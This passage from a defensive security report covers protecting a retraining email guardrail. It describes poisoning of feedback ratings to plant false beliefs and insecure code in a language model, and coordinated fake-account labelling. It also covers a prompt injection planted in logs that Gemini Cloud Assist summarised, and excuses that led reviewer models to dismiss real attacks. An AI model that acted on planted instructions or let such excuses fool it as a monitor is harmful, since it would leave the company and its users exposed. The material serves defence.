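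These percentages don't apply to an email guardrail, because the study used numerical features of software and every file added in retraining came from the attacker, which is a worst case. CADE and Transcendent also rank individual files, whereas the population stability index compares whole periods. But the defender in the study retrained on the most unusual files it had seen, so an attacker could get files into the training data by making them unusual, and that weakness probably does apply to an email guardrail. AdaptiveGuard and Sangfor's novelty score also select unusual inputs, although Sangfor's staff confirm each threat before retraining.

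### Poisoned ratings of a language model's answers

Many developers let users rate a model's answers and then train the model on the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who could write prompts and rate answers but couldn't write the answers. The attacker used prompts that led the model to give a false statement some of the time, and rated the statement up whenever it appeared. The researchers mixed 200 of these ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on them. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the prompts used.

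The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the poisoned ones. Ordinary ratings on other subjects did little to cancel the poisoned ones.

The effect was often weaker when the model wrote its own answer. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the model repeated the claims about invented creatures in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to introduce and appeared in 60% of answers after 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues call the results with a second training method comparable, but report only 11% for multiple-choice questions. They tested small models without the safeguards a commercial developer might use. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed after poisoning, so a developer who relied on such a test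 would not have detected it.

### How eight accounts can outvote everyone else

Suppose the supplier of the email company's guardrail collects labels from users at all its customers. It receives 200,000 labels a month, but only 40 of them are for emails in Portuguese that request a change to an employee's bank details. Then eight coordinated accounts each label ten such emails "harmless".

| Source of the labels | "Attack" | "Harmless" | Share "harmless" |
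|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Eight coordinated accounts | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| Together | 30 | 90 | 75% |

The eight accounts supplied 0.04% of the month's labels but reversed the majority for this kind of email. If honest users give *h* labels, of which a share *q* are "harmless", an attacker needs more than

*h*(1 − 2*q*)

false labels to win a majority. Here that is 40 × 0.5, or 20. The 200,000 doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more feedback on other subjects provides no protection.

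Community Notes, the system that X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts, has a similar weakness. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated accounts that built up rating histories to look like people with different opinions, then all supported the same note. Fewer than ten ratings were enough to move as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold, at an estimated cost of about $30 a note. The simulation covered only the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards that would make repeated manipulation harder.

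### Defences and their costs

The first defence is to record who supplied each label and where each input came from. Employees sign in, so an attacker needs a stolen account to label emails as one of them, but a guardrail supplier knows much less about its customers' users. Stricter identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but Selvam and colleagues warn that they also exclude legitimate contributors. Samples from other companies also need checking. *CAITLYN* (2026), which presents a system that writes its own defences against injections, points out that someone posing as an honest participant could send fabricated attacks to a shared library and cause false alarms or gaps in protection at every company that uses it.

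Records of origin can also become wrong. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) discusses an argument by Louck that an attacker can disguise an untrusted source by having the agent summarise it. If the assistant summarises a stranger's email and the company files the summary as its own text, the company will trust the stranger's words more than it should. The company can give each summary the trust level of its least trusted source, but it will then have to treat much of the assistant's writing as untrusted.

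Limiting each source's weight makes manipulation more expensive. If the guardrail supplier counted only one label per account for each kind of email, the attacker in the example would need 21 accounts instead of eight. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an account with a verified phone number costs $3 a month, so 21 accounts would still cost only $63 a month. The limit would also reduce the influence of an honest accountant who reports 30 real attacks.

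Weighting people by their track record may work better. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) corrupted the ratings of 1,000 of 172,780 active raters. Its method gave those raters an average weight of 0.475, compared with 1.001 for honest raters. But the 1,000 weren't coordinating, and an attacker can build a good record before starting to manipulate the feedback. New employees would also have little influence until they had built a record.

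X now calculates a second score for each note using only ratings from people it asked to contribute, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. If it asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. The email company can't copy this directly because it can't show one employee's private email to randomly chosen colleagues. Instead, it can have an analyst read every label for rare kinds of email. At five minutes each, the 120 labels in the example would take ten hours.

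Human confirmation before training is worth the time only if people check the data that could contain the poison. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer who checked only that each submitted jailbreak was real would have approved all 18 poisoned submissions, because they were real jailbreaks. The poison appeared in the examples generated from them, where a law question labelled "unsafe" would look odd to a careful reader. If 2% of the generated examples are poisoned, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reading that sample takes two and a half hours at a minute per example.

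The attacks and harmless actions that the company already uses as release tests can also reveal poisoning, as long as live data can't change them. Bursztein calls such a fixed collection a "golden" set. It should cover each department, language and file format, since poisoning can ruin one subject and leave the others almost untouched. Even then, it won't reveal a blind spot that depends on a phrase the testers don't know. A fixed baseline for detecting drift will keep triggering alerts about harmless changes, such as the opening of the Lisbon office. The company can add an approved second baseline for those changes and keep the original for comparison.

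Holding new feedback for a week before training gives the company time to discover stolen accounts and coordinated labels. Running the retrained guardrail silently, without acting on its decisions, may then reveal an unexplained change in how it handles one subject. The delay also means the guardrail is always at least a week behind the newest feedback.

If poisoned examples get through anyway, the company has to return to a clean version of the model. Restoring the old model isn't enough if the company retrains from stored examples, as Sangfor does, because the poisoned examples will go into the next version too. The company needs to know which examples went into each version and who supplied them, so that it can remove one source's contributions and retrain. Until it does, the restored model will be vulnerable to every attack fixed since that version, and at Sangfor's pace of about seven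 updates a month, there could soon be many.

### Speed against protection

Each of these checks leaves the system exposed to a known attack for longer. Suppose attackers try a new technique twice a day and one attempt in five succeeds. Three days of checks then allow 1.2 successful attacks on average. Suppose also that one unchecked update in 100 is poisoned, that a poisoned update lets 60 attacks succeed before anyone notices, and that the checks would catch every poisoned update. Skipping the checks then allows 0.6 successful attacks per update on average. On these figures, the checks prevent more attacks than they allow only if they take less than a day and a half.

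The company can avoid most of this conflict by separating the emergency fix from the learning. A person can narrow a permission or write a temporary rule within hours, without training on anything an outsider supplied. If that stops 80% of the attacks, the company can expect only 0.24 successful attacks during three days of checks, which is low enough to let the checks finish. An attacker may still try to provoke a rule that blocks an innocent supplier, which is another reason to let such rules expire.

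The one in 100 and the 60 are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. A company that trains only on attacks written by its own staff faces much less risk from poisoning than one that accepts reports from the public, so it can reasonably move faster. Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid-response system can't adapt quickly, perform well on ordinary requests and resist manipulated data all at once. That may be too pessimistic, since the injection-resistant model removed the false alarms in their own test. However, it stopped only attacks that hadn't adapted to it.

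Fast updates also measurably improve detection. In *CAITLYN*'s tests, attackers who could see the defence rules rewrote their attacks to get past them. A single update restored detection of all 38 rewritten attacks, but the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. At the email company, that would mean 20,000 false alarms a month instead of 4,000, so even an update free of manipulation needs checking before it reaches everyone.

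### Logs and automated reviewers as targets

A thief who copies the company's logs gets private emails, attacks that worked, and the guardrail's scores, which show how close each failed attack came to getting through. Someone who can alter the logs can hide an attack or change the labels used for training. The company should therefore keep attack texts in a separate, encrypted store and let the software that writes logs add entries but not edit them. It should also block the assistant from searching that store, because an employee's question about payroll could otherwise lead the assistant to read an old injection and follow it.

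Automated reviewers have to read hostile text. The security company Tenable (2025) found a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google tool that can summarise a customer's logs. An attacker could plant an instruction in a log entry by sending an ordinary web request. The tool processed the instruction when the customer later asked about the logs. The customer could see the instruction only by opening the full entry. Google has fixed the flaw.

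A reviewing model told to treat everything it reads as data can still be misled by false claims in that data. In Canale's simulated company, planted commands such as "classify as benign" almost never worked, but plausible excuses did, such as a note that the responsible team had authorised the action. An automated attacker wrote the excuses, saw only the reviewer's verdict, and tried again. One of Google's smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had already dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without any excuse. The attacker got it to dismiss 22% of the other 27 at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The larger Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt, and that figure did not rise with three more.

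Limiting what the model could dismiss reduced these rates to 30% and 8%. In Canale's complete system, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time, because each attack had also raised an alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven is a small sample, but a reviewer's decision should still rest partly on information that an outsider can't write. For the email company, this includes the actual recipient, the attached file and whether the employee had written to that address before.

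The reviewer's written criteria need protection as well. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that grade other models' work, found that changes to the grading instructions can shift a model's judgements, even if the model scores well on benchmarks. The email company should require a second person to approve any change to the criteria, and then rerun the reviewer on a fixed set of confirmed attacks. The reviewer should not be able to send messages or open other files, so that an attacker who deceives it can cause only a wrong verdict.
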